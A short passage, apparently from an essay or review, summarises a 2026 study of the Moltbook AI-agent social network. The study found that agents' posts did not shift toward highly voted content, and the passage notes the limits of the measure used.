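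Visible approval has little effect on agents in some settings. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied Moltbook, a social network with about 2.6 million registered AI agents. They compared each agent's last ten posts with its next ten to see whether the agent shifted toward the posts that had received the most votes and away from those that had received the fewest. Agents shifted no more than they would have if the votes had been random. Commenting on another agent's post didn't make an agent's later posts more like it either. The measure tracks the overall content and wording of posts, so it could miss the spread of a narrow habit. The agents also had less reason to learn from approval than Vaid's did, since an upvote doesn't help an agent finish a task.
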